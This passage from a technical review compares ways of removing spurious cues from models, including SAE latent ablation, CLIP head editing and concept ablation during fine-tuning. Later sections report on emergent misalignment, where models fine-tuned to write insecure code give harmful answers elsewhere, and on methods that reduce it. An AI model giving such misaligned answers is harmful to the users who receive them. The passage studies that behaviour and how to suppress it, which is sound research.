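Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data. At N = 10, SCR's correlation with true quality was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often. Chanin takes this variation as further evidence that SCR is unreliable, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of the variation could be chance. Chanin concedes that sampling noise contributes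 to it.

The audit has other limitations, most of which Chanin lists. All the training experiments used Gemma-2-2B, and the four long training runs had one random seed each. Real features may also differ from those in the generator. Chanin describes SCR as choosing latents by differences in mean activation, without the probe's weights, which isn't quite how *SAEBench* describes it. This difference is unlikely to affect the results on real models, because Chanin's averages closely matched the published *SAEBench* scores at N = 10 and were within the noise at N = 500.

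### Telling a broken SAE from a working one

SCR did well on a simpler check. Chanin took the smaller Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its directions, so that each latent was active on the right inputs but pointed the wrong way. In a reduced version of the test at N = 10, the original SAE had an SCR of 0.208 and the shuffled one had −0.002. An SAE with random weights and about the same number of active latents also scored −0.002.

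The tests that use latents only to make predictions can't detect the shuffled directions. Probes on five latents scored 0.858 with the original SAE and 0.857 with the shuffled one. Ablation subtracts exactly these directions, so the most reliable test in the audit can't detect a fault in something that SHIFT depends on.

RAVEL, the suite's test of whether one fact can be edited without changing others, may be a better guide. Its score for separating facts detected both broken SAEs and was among the least noisy in the audit. But changing a fact in a language model's output differs from removing a cue from a classifier.

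### Ranking SAEs and repairing classifiers

The audit gives good reasons not to choose between similar SAEs by their SCR scores, but it doesn't show that ablating latents fails as a repair. A ranking can be wrong whether all the SAEs are useful for debiasing or none are. Chanin doesn't run SHIFT or compare ablation with DFR, LEACE or any other repair.

On the larger Gemma Scope SAE, ablating 10 latents closed only 17 percent of the gap to the oracle, and ablating 500 closed 35 percent. These scores suggest that automatically zeroing a fixed number of latents and doing nothing else is a weak repair. But someone repairing a single classifier can choose the latents individually and retrain the probe. SHIFT matched the oracle's average accuracy on Gemma-2-2B this way. Neither that result nor the doubts about whether simpler methods would do as well depend on SCR.

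The audit makes it harder to choose an SAE for SHIFT. Someone whose data contains only male professors and female nurses can't compute SCR on their own task, because all three accuracies in the formula require balanced data. They would have to rely on scores from other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues already advised in 2024 that SCR should only supplement other tests, and they recommended checking it against different sparsity levels and training stages.

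## Removing features from image models on Waterbirds and CelebA

The SHIFT experiments leave out group DRO, JTT and DFR because the ambiguous set contains no counterexamples for those methods to use. Researchers who edit image models have mostly used Waterbirds and CelebA, where the group methods' results are well known. This makes editing easier to compare with the group methods, but the networks and the labels still differ. Most of the editing experiments use CLIP, an image-and-text model, without training it on either dataset.

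### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on a very large set of captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a bird, one writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task. CLIP's bias therefore can't come from the correlation in the Waterbirds training set. CLIP probably associates waterbirds with water because photographs on the web often show them together.

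The two text vectors act as a last layer. If **x** is the image vector and **t**_w and **t**_l are the text vectors for the two classes, each of length one, CLIP answers "waterbird" when

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_w - \mathbf{t}_l) > 0.$$

In the experiments below, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus one extra vector, the class token, from which it computes **x**. In every layer, several components called *attention heads* copy information from the patches to the class token. Each head adds its output to what is already there. Apart from a normalisation step, the image vector is therefore a sum,

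$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_h \mathbf{c}_h + \text{other contributions},$$

and head h adds **c**_h·(**t**_w − **t**_l) to the score.

### Removing attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to remove a cue. They first found that the attention heads in the last four layers contribute most of what directly affects the output. They then labelled these heads with an algorithm called TextSpan:

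1. Record a head's output on many images.
2. From a large pool of image descriptions, pick the one whose text vector accounts for most of the variation in those outputs.
3. Subtract that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeat.

When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the CLIP attention heads associated with geographic and other locations, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 48 to 73 percent. The top descriptions for one head included "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", and those for another included "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior". As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result, according to the project page, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation*. This control is stricter than ablating random SAE latents, most of which are inactive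 on any given image.

The method needs no group labels or cue labels, but it does need a person who knows that the background shouldn't affect the classification and can recognise a location head from its descriptions. SHIFT similarly needs a person to interpret latents.

Suppose the location heads add −0.8 to the score of a gull in a forest and everything else adds 0.5. The total is −0.3, so CLIP classifies the gull as a landbird. Without the location heads, the score is 0.5, and CLIP correctly classifies the gull as a waterbird.

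Removing a direction from **x** is the same as changing the weights of a linear classifier, as shown earlier, but changing the last layer can't always reproduce the effect of removing a head. Two heads may write along the same direction, one in response to the forest and the other in response to the bird's feet, and the last layer receives only their sum. Head ablation can remove the first contribution and keep the second. It could therefore help where DFR can't, although no result so far shows that it does.

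### Removing singular vectors

A head can also write several kinds of information, and ablating it removes them all. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, introduce a finer method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). It divides each head into 64 parts by *singular value decomposition*, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple ones. The matrix W that determines what a head copies becomes

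$$\mathbf{z}W = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\,(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

For a patch vector **z**, part j measures how much of **u**ⱼ the patch contains, scales that amount by the singular value σⱼ, and writes the result along **v**ⱼ. Setting σⱼ to zero removes part j from the head and leaves the other 63 unchanged.

On Waterbirds, SITH works as follows:

1. Decompose the 64 heads in the last four layers of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14. This gives 4,096 singular vectors.
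2. Describe each **v**ⱼ by five concepts from ConceptNet, a dictionary of more than a million words and phrases. The algorithm picks concepts whose text vectors add up to something close to **v**ⱼ, and it favours concepts that resemble those already chosen.
3. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each set of concepts relates to background or location.
4. Set σⱼ to zero for every vector with a rating of 3 or more.

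One of the vectors has the concepts "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". It belongs to the head that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled with the Arizona desert and Alberta.

| Edit to CLIP ViT-L/14 | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values, mean of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads | 81.8 | 68.0 |
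| Background singular vectors (SITH) | 82.7 | 70.6 |

SITH is 2.6 points ahead of head ablation on the worst group. However, Gentile and colleagues recomputed the head-ablation result by setting the heads' output to zero, and got 68.0 percent, below the 73 percent that Gandelsman and colleagues originally reported. Gandelsman and colleagues generally replace a component with its mean instead. Zeroing also removes a head's average contribution to the score, which can shift all images towards one class, as probably happened with SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B before retraining. If that explains the gap, SITH might also score higher with mean ablation. The table is therefore weak evidence that dividing heads into parts improves the repair.

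SITH uses no labels and no Waterbirds images, and Gentile and colleagues call it data-free. It does use the average of CLIP's vectors for about 12 million captioned images, which makes image and text vectors easier to compare. The language model does the reading that SHIFT leaves to a person, but someone still has to name the cue in the prompt, which asks about background and location.

### Ablating SAE latents layer by layer

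Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested SAE latents on both datasets. They used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and SAEs with 49,152 latents on each of its twelve layers. They trained some SAEs on ImageNet and others on CelebA or Waterbirds.

To select latents, they split the training images into a set A in which the cue is present and a set B in which it is absent. In each layer, they kept the latents whose average activation is higher on A by more than a threshold τ:

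$$F_\tau = \Big\{\, j : \bar f_j^{\,A} - \bar f_j^{\,B} > \tau \,\Big\}$$

They set these latents to zero, one layer at a time, and searched for the best τ between 0.000001 and 1. Under a *strict* rule, they chose the τ that did best on both average and worst-group accuracy. Under a *relaxed* rule, they favoured worst-group accuracy and let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4 percent.

The split requires a cue label for every training image, and the search requires group labels for the validation images. Both datasets already include class labels, so anyone with these cue and group labels could run group DRO.

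The best results were as follows:

| Task | Rule | Layer | Average, before and after | Worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | strict | 7 | 92.8 → 93.6 | 77.8 → 81.1 |
| CelebA | relaxed | 9 | 92.8 → 94.7 | 77.8 → 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | strict | 2 | 68.8 → 69.0 | 22.4 → 24.6 |
| Waterbirds | relaxed | 5 | 68.8 → 70.1 | 22.4 → 36.6 |

Joseph and colleagues chose the threshold τ on validation images and measured accuracy on a separate test set. However, they apparently used test accuracy to choose which SAEs to report. They tried 58 combinations of SAE and layer for CelebA and 36 for Waterbirds, and their main results show the best SAE for each layer. For layer 2 on Waterbirds, they pair an average accuracy of 71.95 percent with a worst-group accuracy of 24.61 percent, but the detailed results show that these come from two different SAEs. The SAE with the worst-group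 accuracy of 24.61 percent averaged only 68.99 percent.

The strict gains are also small in absolute terms. The steps between CelebA scores imply 720 test images, 180 of them in the worst group, so an increase from 77.8 to 81.1 percent means six more images classified correctly. On Waterbirds, the steps imply about 640 images in the worst group, so the strict gain is about 14 images. Of the 36 combinations, 5 improved worst-group accuracy, 2 reduced it and 29 left it unchanged. The SAEs trained on Waterbirds images made no difference in any layer.

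Ablating random latents changed almost nothing. Ablating neurons selected by the same rule raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 78.9 percent under the strict rule and 80.6 percent under the relaxed one, but had no effect on Waterbirds in any layer. Ablating latents therefore works better than ablating neurons, but its effect on Waterbirds is still much weaker than that of ablating heads in the larger model.

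### Why the selection works poorly on Waterbirds

One likely reason is that the split separates the birds as well as the backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,241 images have a water background, and 85 percent of them show a waterbird. Of the 3,554 images with a land background, only 1.6 percent do. Consider two ideal latents, one with activation 1 on every water background and the other with activation 1 on every waterbird, and 0 otherwise:

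| Latent | Average on water | Average on land | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water background | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Waterbird | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

Any threshold below 0.84 selects both latents, and ablating the second removes the signal the classifier is meant to use. Real latents also differ in how strongly they activate, so a waterbird latent can easily have the larger difference. As with LEACE, comparing averages within each class would avoid the problem but requires group labels for the training images.

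The problem should be milder on CelebA. More than 90 percent of the blond people in the training set are women, compared with about half of the others, so an ideal latent for women would have a difference of only about 0.4, which fits the better CelebA results. The best layer was also earlier on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature such as a landscape may be easiest to separate in early layers, before it becomes entangled with other features, while a localised one such as blond hair may be easier to separate in later layers.

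The rule may also miss half of the cue. It selects latents that are more active when the cue is present, and the paper defines "present" on Waterbirds as a water background. Taken literally, the rule would keep latents for forests, although forests are probably what makes CLIP misclassify waterbirds on land. The paper shows examples of latents for both backgrounds, so the researchers may have applied the rule in both directions.

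The same selection method worked better against *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture. For this test, Joseph and colleagues added text to each of their ImageNet images, so the sets with and without text contained the same objects and any difference in activation reflected only the text. Ablating 495 latents in the last layer raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images, from 66 to 72 percent, from 63 to 67 percent, and from 54 to 79 percent, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

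The strongest existing defence, a learned token placed before the class name, reached 73, 66 and 83 percent, and combining it with latent ablation gave 73, 67 and 88 percent. Latent ablation was about as good as a specialised method here, and sometimes improved that method's results when the two were combined. The paired images may explain this, but they are a form of edited data, and a developer could use the same pairs for counterfactual augmentation.

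### Select-and-Project

Zeroing a latent subtracts its decoder direction from the activations. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the encoder's weights, which determine when a latent becomes active, give a better direction to remove. Their method, Select-and-Project, edits the final image vector of CLIP ViT-B/16. It uses an SAE with 16,384 latents and a reference set of images labelled by gender:

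1. For each latent, compare how its values are distributed on images of women and of men, before the SAE sets small values to zero. Keep the latents with the largest differences.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from these values.
3. Add up the encoder directions of the chosen latents, weighted by the regression's coefficients. This gives a single vector **v**.
4. Remove **v** from every image vector by projection.

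The values in step 1 are linear in the image vector **x**. If E_S holds the encoder directions of the chosen latents and **w** the coefficients from step 2, the regression's score is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(E_S^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \text{constant}) = (E_S\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{constant}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = E_S\mathbf{w}.$$

So **v** holds the weights of a linear gender probe on **x**, and step 4 is one round of iterative nullspace projection. The SAE only limits which directions the probe can use. A comparison with an ordinary gender probe or LEACE, fitted on the same reference set, would show whether this limit helps, but the main CelebA comparisons include neither.

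On CelebA, the intended signal is hair color and the cue is gender, as in the group DRO experiments. The paper reports two measures. KL divergence compares the share of women and men among the images retrieved for a query with their share in the dataset, and is 0 if they match. Worst-group AUC measures how well CLIP ranks hair color in the group where it does worst. These results use the selection in step 1:

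| Edit | KL divergence | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Latents set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection with decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection with encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projection with interpolated encoder directions | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Removing the encoder direction reduces the gender imbalance most, but it considerably lowers accuracy on hair color. One would expect this if blondness correlates with being female in the reference set, because the gender probe would then partly measure hair color. Interpolating between encoder weights before the projection recovers nearly all the accuracy but keeps only 44 percent of the reduction in KL divergence.

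The result for zeroed latents may be worse than necessary because that edit replaces the image vector with the SAE's reconstruction, dropping the error term that SHIFT keeps. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's image vectors with SAE reconstructions without removing any latents. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 51.8 percent to between 47.5 and 49.4 percent on 200 bird species, and from 56.6 percent to between 30.6 and 39.5 percent on a set of small everyday images. Bărbălau and colleagues would need to report results for the unedited reconstruction to separate this loss from the effect of removing gender.

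Their headline result is that interpolated projection improves on conventional SAE use by a factor of 3.2, with a KL divergence of 0.079 compared with 0.260. The conventional method in this comparison picks latents with a linear probe and does worse than leaving CLIP unmodified. With the better selection method, zeroing latents gives 0.061, which is lower than interpolated projection's 0.079, but it ruins the ranking of hair color.

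The paper also tests gender bias in searches such as "burglar" or "violent person" on FairFace, a demographically balanced collection of more than 100,000 faces. Encoder directions gave a KL divergence 2.5 times lower than decoder directions and 1.3 times lower than zeroed latents. This result supports the preference for encoder weights, but the searches have no correct answer, so the test can't measure whether the edit preserves an intended signal.

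### Comparison with group DRO, JTT and DFR

On Waterbirds, we can at least list the worst-group accuracies side by side. In the last three rows, "before" is the accuracy of an ERM classifier.

| Repair | Network | Trained on Waterbirds? | Labels for the repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, strict | CLIP ViT-B/32 | only some SAEs | cue in training, groups in validation | 22.4 | 24.6 |
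| SAE latents, relaxed | CLIP ViT-B/32 | only some SAEs | cue in training, groups in validation | 22.4 | 36.6 |
| Location heads | CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | none | 48 | 73 |
| SITH | CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | none | 47.9 | 70.6 |
| JTT | ResNet-50 | yes | groups in validation | 74.9 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | yes | groups in training and validation | 74.9 | 91.4 |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | yes | groups in validation | 74.9 | 92.9 |

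The results reported for the group methods have changed little since 2022. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6 percent for group DRO.

SITH and head ablation leave CLIP slightly below the ERM classifier that the group methods are meant to improve. But that classifier was trained on 4,795 labelled bird pictures and CLIP on none, so the gap is weak evidence about feature removal. CLIP's rise in average accuracy isn't comparable with the group methods' results either. CLIP's averages probably count every test image equally, and the background doesn't predict the type of bird in the test set, so relying on it less should raise them. The group methods' averages give more weight to the common groups, in which the background helps identify the bird.

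The fairest comparison in the table is between SITH and head ablation, which use the same network and the same information. The SAE results are harder to compare with these because they come from a smaller CLIP model that starts 25 points lower. Still, the SAE method used more labels and gained less.

It also does worse than DFR with the same labels available. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and reached 88.2 percent, using no labels beyond the validation set that Joseph and colleagues also had. The backbones differ, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. Fitting a last layer to CLIP ViT-B/32 with the same validation images would settle this and take little computing time.

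DFR needs labelled images, so it isn't a fair comparison for someone who has none. SITH and head ablation gain more than 20 points from a description of the cue, which none of the group methods can do. A fairer comparison would be with other text-based edits, such as removing the direction between "water background" and "land background" from the whole image vector. Gentile and colleagues don't include such an edit in their Waterbirds comparison.

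There is no usable comparison on CelebA. Joseph and colleagues reversed the usual task, making gender the intended signal and blond hair the spurious cue, so their 81.1 and 86.7 percent can't be compared with group DRO's 88.9. Bărbălau and colleagues kept the usual task but report AUC, which depends only on how the classifier ranks images, not on its decision threshold.

### Feature removal and group methods in one experiment

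No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare SAE-based editing with group DRO, JTT or DFR in the same table on these benchmarks, though one may exist. Two papers make similar comparisons using other kinds of edit.

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ablates attention heads but chooses them with labels instead of text descriptions. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses only images whose background doesn't match the bird. For each head, it measures how often that head makes the largest signed contribution to the correct class over the other, and compares the images CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. The heads that stand out on the wrong answers probably carry the background, so the method sets their outputs to their mean. Yeo and colleagues found no difference between this and setting them to zero, which is some evidence against the explanation above for the two head-ablation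 results.

A second step uses GPT-4o's list of visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds to strengthen the heads that encode the class. However, the paper's example of such a difference, "water background" versus "land background", is the spurious cue itself.

Yeo and colleagues report a gain of more than 50 percent in worst-group accuracy over methods that edit CLIP without training, including two that project directions out of the whole image or text vector. Those methods don't use group labels, so the researchers also test a version of their method that uses CLIP's guesses about the background. They also compare a JTT classifier trained on CLIP's activations with and without their edit. This comparison can show whether feature removal adds anything to a group method, because the network and training data stay the same. The researchers leave out CelebA because they found no significant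 gender bias in zero-shot CLIP.

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) starts from an ERM classifier, as DFR does, and edits a single weight to reduce the classifier's reliance on the cue. It compares this edit with group DRO, JTT, DFR and several newer methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, it reports the highest worst-group accuracy of any method compared, including those that use group labels. On CelebA, it claims only the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy among methods that don't use group labels.

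If the edit is too strong, accuracy falls on a group that had depended on the cue, and that group becomes the new worst one. The paper sets the strength by binary search, stopping before the worst group changes. Identifying the worst group requires group labels on at least some images, so the method relies on them more than its category suggests.

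## Ablating concepts while a language model is fine-tuned

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes unwanted concepts while a language model is learning the task, so the model has to fit the data in another way. SHIFT, by contrast, edits a classifier that has already learned to use the cue. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, including Marks and Karvonen, introduced CAFT in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) and presented the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

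Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In the experiments on spurious cues, the cue predicts the right answer in all of those examples, as gender does in the ambiguous set of biographies.

### How CAFT works

CAFT has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, using either principal component analysis (PCA) or an SAE.
2. Have a person read the texts that score highest along each direction and pick out the directions that stand for something the model shouldn't use.
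3. Fine-tune the model with those directions projected out of its activations.
4. Run the fine-tuned model without the projection.

For the PCA version, the researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model normally. They then compute how its activations differ from the original model's and find the directions along which these differences vary most. For the SAE version, they rank latents in several ways and read the top ones. Both versions use only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. Neither needs labels for the cue or examples in which the cue fails, but the person in step 2 has to know the intended task.

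If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one that span everything the person rejected, the projection is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - VV^{\top}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

for a single direction **v**. This removes more than SHIFT does. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) again and an activation vector of (5, 10). If the latent's activation is 5, SHIFT subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (2, 6), which still has a component of 6 along the direction. The projection subtracts (6.6, 8.8) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has none. CAFT therefore uses the SAE only to find directions, and it removes whatever other latents or the error term contribute along them.

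### Why removal during training changes what the model learns

Suppose the activations contain a cue of strength 3 and an intended signal of strength 1, and both have the same sign as the label on every training example. A linear classifier starts with zero weight on each. Every training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so the cue's weight grows three times as fast as the signal's, and the cue contributes nine times as much to the score. The classifier is therefore wrong whenever the cue has the opposite sign to the label.

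When the cue is projected out of the activations during training, the classifier's weight on it stays at zero, and the weight on the intended signal grows until the classifier fits the data. The classifier then labels the reversed examples correctly, even after the cue is restored to the activations.

The post *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports on a language model fine-tuned to tell Spanish code from English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, the model classified the text by language rather than by whether it was code or prose.

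In the linear example, removing the cue after training would also work, because the intended signal already has a small weight of the right sign. It may not work in a deep network, because once the network can fit the training data using the cue, further training does little to develop features for a harder signal. This probably happened to the small networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on pictures of cars and trucks.

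The projection also blocks learning in the layers on either side of it. Let **δ** be the gradient at the output of a layer that computes W**h**′. The gradient for its weights is **δh**′ᵀ, and the part that concerns reading from **v** is

$$(\boldsymbol{\delta}\,\mathbf{h}'^{\top})\,\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\delta}\,(\mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{v}) = 0.$$

Projecting **v** out of a layer's input during fine-tuning keeps that layer from learning to read from **v**. The gradient that reaches earlier layers also has no component along **v**, so they don't learn to write more of it. But later layers might rebuild the concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which applies the single-direction formula to a finished model, repeats the projection at all 80 layers for this reason.

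CAFT removes the projection after training, which restores whatever use the original model made of the concept. It can stop fine-tuning from adding reliance on gender, but it isn't designed to remove a gender bias the model already had. In SHIFT with retraining, the probe also learns with the ablations in place, but they stay in place when the classifier is used.

### Two tasks with a perfect cue

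In the first task, the model has to choose the grammatically correct pronoun to complete a sentence. The spurious cue is a correlation between gender and profession. A training question might offer "she" and "him" for the gap in "The nurse sat down because ___ was tired", where "she" fits both the grammar and the stereotype. The test set reverses the correlation, so the options might be "he" and "her", and a model that relies on the stereotype would wrongly pick "her".

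The second task presents two questions at once, each with its own set of answers, and the model must learn to answer the intended question and ignore the other. The questions cover topics such as sports, sentiment and grammar. The right answers to the two questions always agree in training and always disagree in the test set.

On a test set that contains only mismatched examples, each with two options, a model that relies entirely on the cue scores 0 percent, while guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy on this set corresponds to the average over the mismatched groups in the biography experiment, not to worst-group accuracy.

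After ordinary fine-tuning, the models followed the cue in the pronoun task and in most of the double-question settings. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy on the reversed test sets from near 0 to near 100 percent. SAE latents worked better than principal components. The directions found concerned gender and profession in the pronoun task, and the topics of the individual questions in the double-question settings.

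The reported number of successes differs between versions of the workshop paper. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), an early version that used only SAE latents, reports that ablation completely eliminated the gender cue and succeeded in 10 of 16 double-question settings. Its abstract on the conference's site gives 12 of 16. Another workshop version, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports success in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more than random ablation achieved. The last two counts probably describe the same results, since 12 of 16 double-question settings plus the pronoun task would make 13 of 17.

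The ICML abstract gives no count. These totals don't show how many settings CAFT repaired, because ordinary fine-tuning already generalised correctly in some settings.

One of the failures paired a question about subject-verb agreement with a question about pronouns. Casademunt and colleagues found it difficult to isolate features for these closely related concepts. This is a serious limitation for spurious cues in general, because people are most likely to overlook a cue that resembles the intended signal.

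### Principal components against SAE latents

The comparison with PCA is better evidence for SAEs than most of the results on biographies, because the two versions of CAFT differ mainly in whether the directions come from PCA or an SAE. Both use a human judge and the same projection, and neither uses labels for the cue.

The SAE probably does better because it learned its dictionary from other text. In general text, gender and grammar vary separately, so an SAE is more likely to give them different latents. When the cue and the intended signal agree in every training example, fine-tuning can change the model's use of both together. A principal component of that change may mix the two, in which case projecting it out would remove part of the intended signal.

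By contrast, principal components worked better than SAE latents against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablating the principal components reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in one model and 6-fold in another.

Other researchers have found that a single direction controls much of this misalignment. If so, PCA on the change in activations could find that direction directly, while an SAE might split it across several latents, some of which a person might miss. The SAE's advantage therefore seems to depend on whether its dictionary separates the concepts that matter for the task.

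As with SHIFT, labelling other text for the cue might give the same separation with less work. For the double questions, one could take the difference between average activations on sports questions and on other questions, then project it out. Casademunt and colleagues compare their selected directions with random ones but not with directions from labelled text, so it is unclear whether the SAE provides anything that a few hundred labelled sentences couldn't.

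### Baselines that change the data

For emergent misalignment, Casademunt and colleagues compared CAFT with training on fewer examples to test whether CAFT worked only by making the model learn less. At the same level of insecure coding, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Choosing which directions to ablate by interpreting them also worked better than ablating random or top-ranked directions.

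None of these controls fixes the problem by changing the data. Casademunt and colleagues say they can't claim CAFT is the best method for their tasks, and that examples of good behaviour would probably work better against emergent misalignment. They propose CAFT for cases where such data is unavailable, for instance because a model behaves well in every test its developers can run.

Data edits would be easy for the two cue tasks. In one, a program could swap the two answers to the unwanted question in half of the examples, which would break the link between that question and the right answer. In the pronoun task, it could swap the professions or replace them with a neutral word such as "person". Both edits require knowing which signal is the cue, but the person who rejects directions in CAFT also needs to know this.

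In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested an even simpler change to the data. They have every training prompt include an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, and they leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The idea is that training is less likely to teach a model to follow the cue unprompted if the prompts already tell it to.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Reviews that mentioned the ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4 in training, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this correlation. Without an instruction, the model's accuracy was much lower than that of a model trained without the spurious correlation. The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy.

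Specific instructions about which reviews to rate higher worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. So this method also needs someone who knows the cue, though they only have to write a sentence. It can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a separate experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction far less effective.

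The restaurant task is a little easier than CAFT's tasks because the model has to learn something about sentiment to fit the training data. The cue alone doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 4, or a 0 from a 2. Wichers and colleagues didn't run CAFT, and nobody seems to have tried inoculation prompting on the pronoun or double-question tasks.

An SAE can also help someone decide how to change the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses groups of SAE features to find unwanted patterns in chat models' training data. The possible repairs it lists include data filtering, inoculation prompting and edits to the model's activations.

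### Which part of the ablation does the work

Researchers working on *persona vectors*, directions for character traits, reduced unwanted traits by adding the trait's direction during training, so that the model didn't need to learn the trait itself. They found it puzzling that CAFT gets a similar result by subtracting a direction. But zero has no special meaning in a model's activations, so setting a component to zero could push the model towards misalignment.

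In a reply on the forum where the group announced CAFT, Casademunt reported tests that separate two effects of the projection. One variant changes the activations but lets gradients through as usual. Another blocks the gradients along the unwanted directions but leaves the activations alone. The tests used principal components and two models with emergent misalignment:

| Variant | First model | Second model |
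|---|---|---|
| Changed activations only | almost as good as CAFT | no reduction |
| Blocked gradients only | did not work | most of CAFT's effect |

Further tests suggested that the ablation pushes the first model towards misalignment during training, as adding a persona vector would. The second model seems to benefit mainly because fine-tuning can't strengthen the blocked directions.

This matters less for spurious cues. Adding the same push towards "female" to every sentence gives the model no information about which answer is right, so it can't replace a cue that varies between examples. Casademunt also suggests that ablation may be the better choice for spurious correlations, because it prevents the model from using an axis either way, provided that the researchers find all the directions for the concept. But the tests covered only emergent misalignment, so this suggestion hasn't been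 tested on spurious correlations.

### Later methods and returning behaviour

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that a model may need the ablated concept for the task. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and restricts only the changes to the weights:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
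2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the change, **uv**ᵀ, by singular value decomposition.
3. Start again from the original model and remove this pattern from every gradient G:

$$G \leftarrow G - (\mathbf{u}^{\top}G\,\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

GRASP needs neither labels nor a judge. It assumes that the cue causes one strong, uniform change, while the task causes many smaller ones. That may be reasonable for a malicious tone shared by thousands of varied programs. In a double-question task, the strongest change could just as well come from the intended question, and nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake. The paper suggests that a person could inspect the pattern first, but the method would then need a judge.

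On insecure code, the paper lists these results for a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code written, as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, three passes over the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The CAFT rows probably come from the earlier paper. They imply an 8-fold reduction with principal components, but Casademunt and colleagues report an 18-fold reduction for their 32-billion-parameter model, so the rows may not share a baseline.

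Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70 percent of it from right-leaning posts. This raised the probability of right-leaning answers to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. The probability rose only to 0.397 with GRASP, and to 0.459 when activations were ablated during training. The ablation used directions that GRASP had chosen automatically, so the experiment tests CAFT's projection without the interpretation that normally precedes it.

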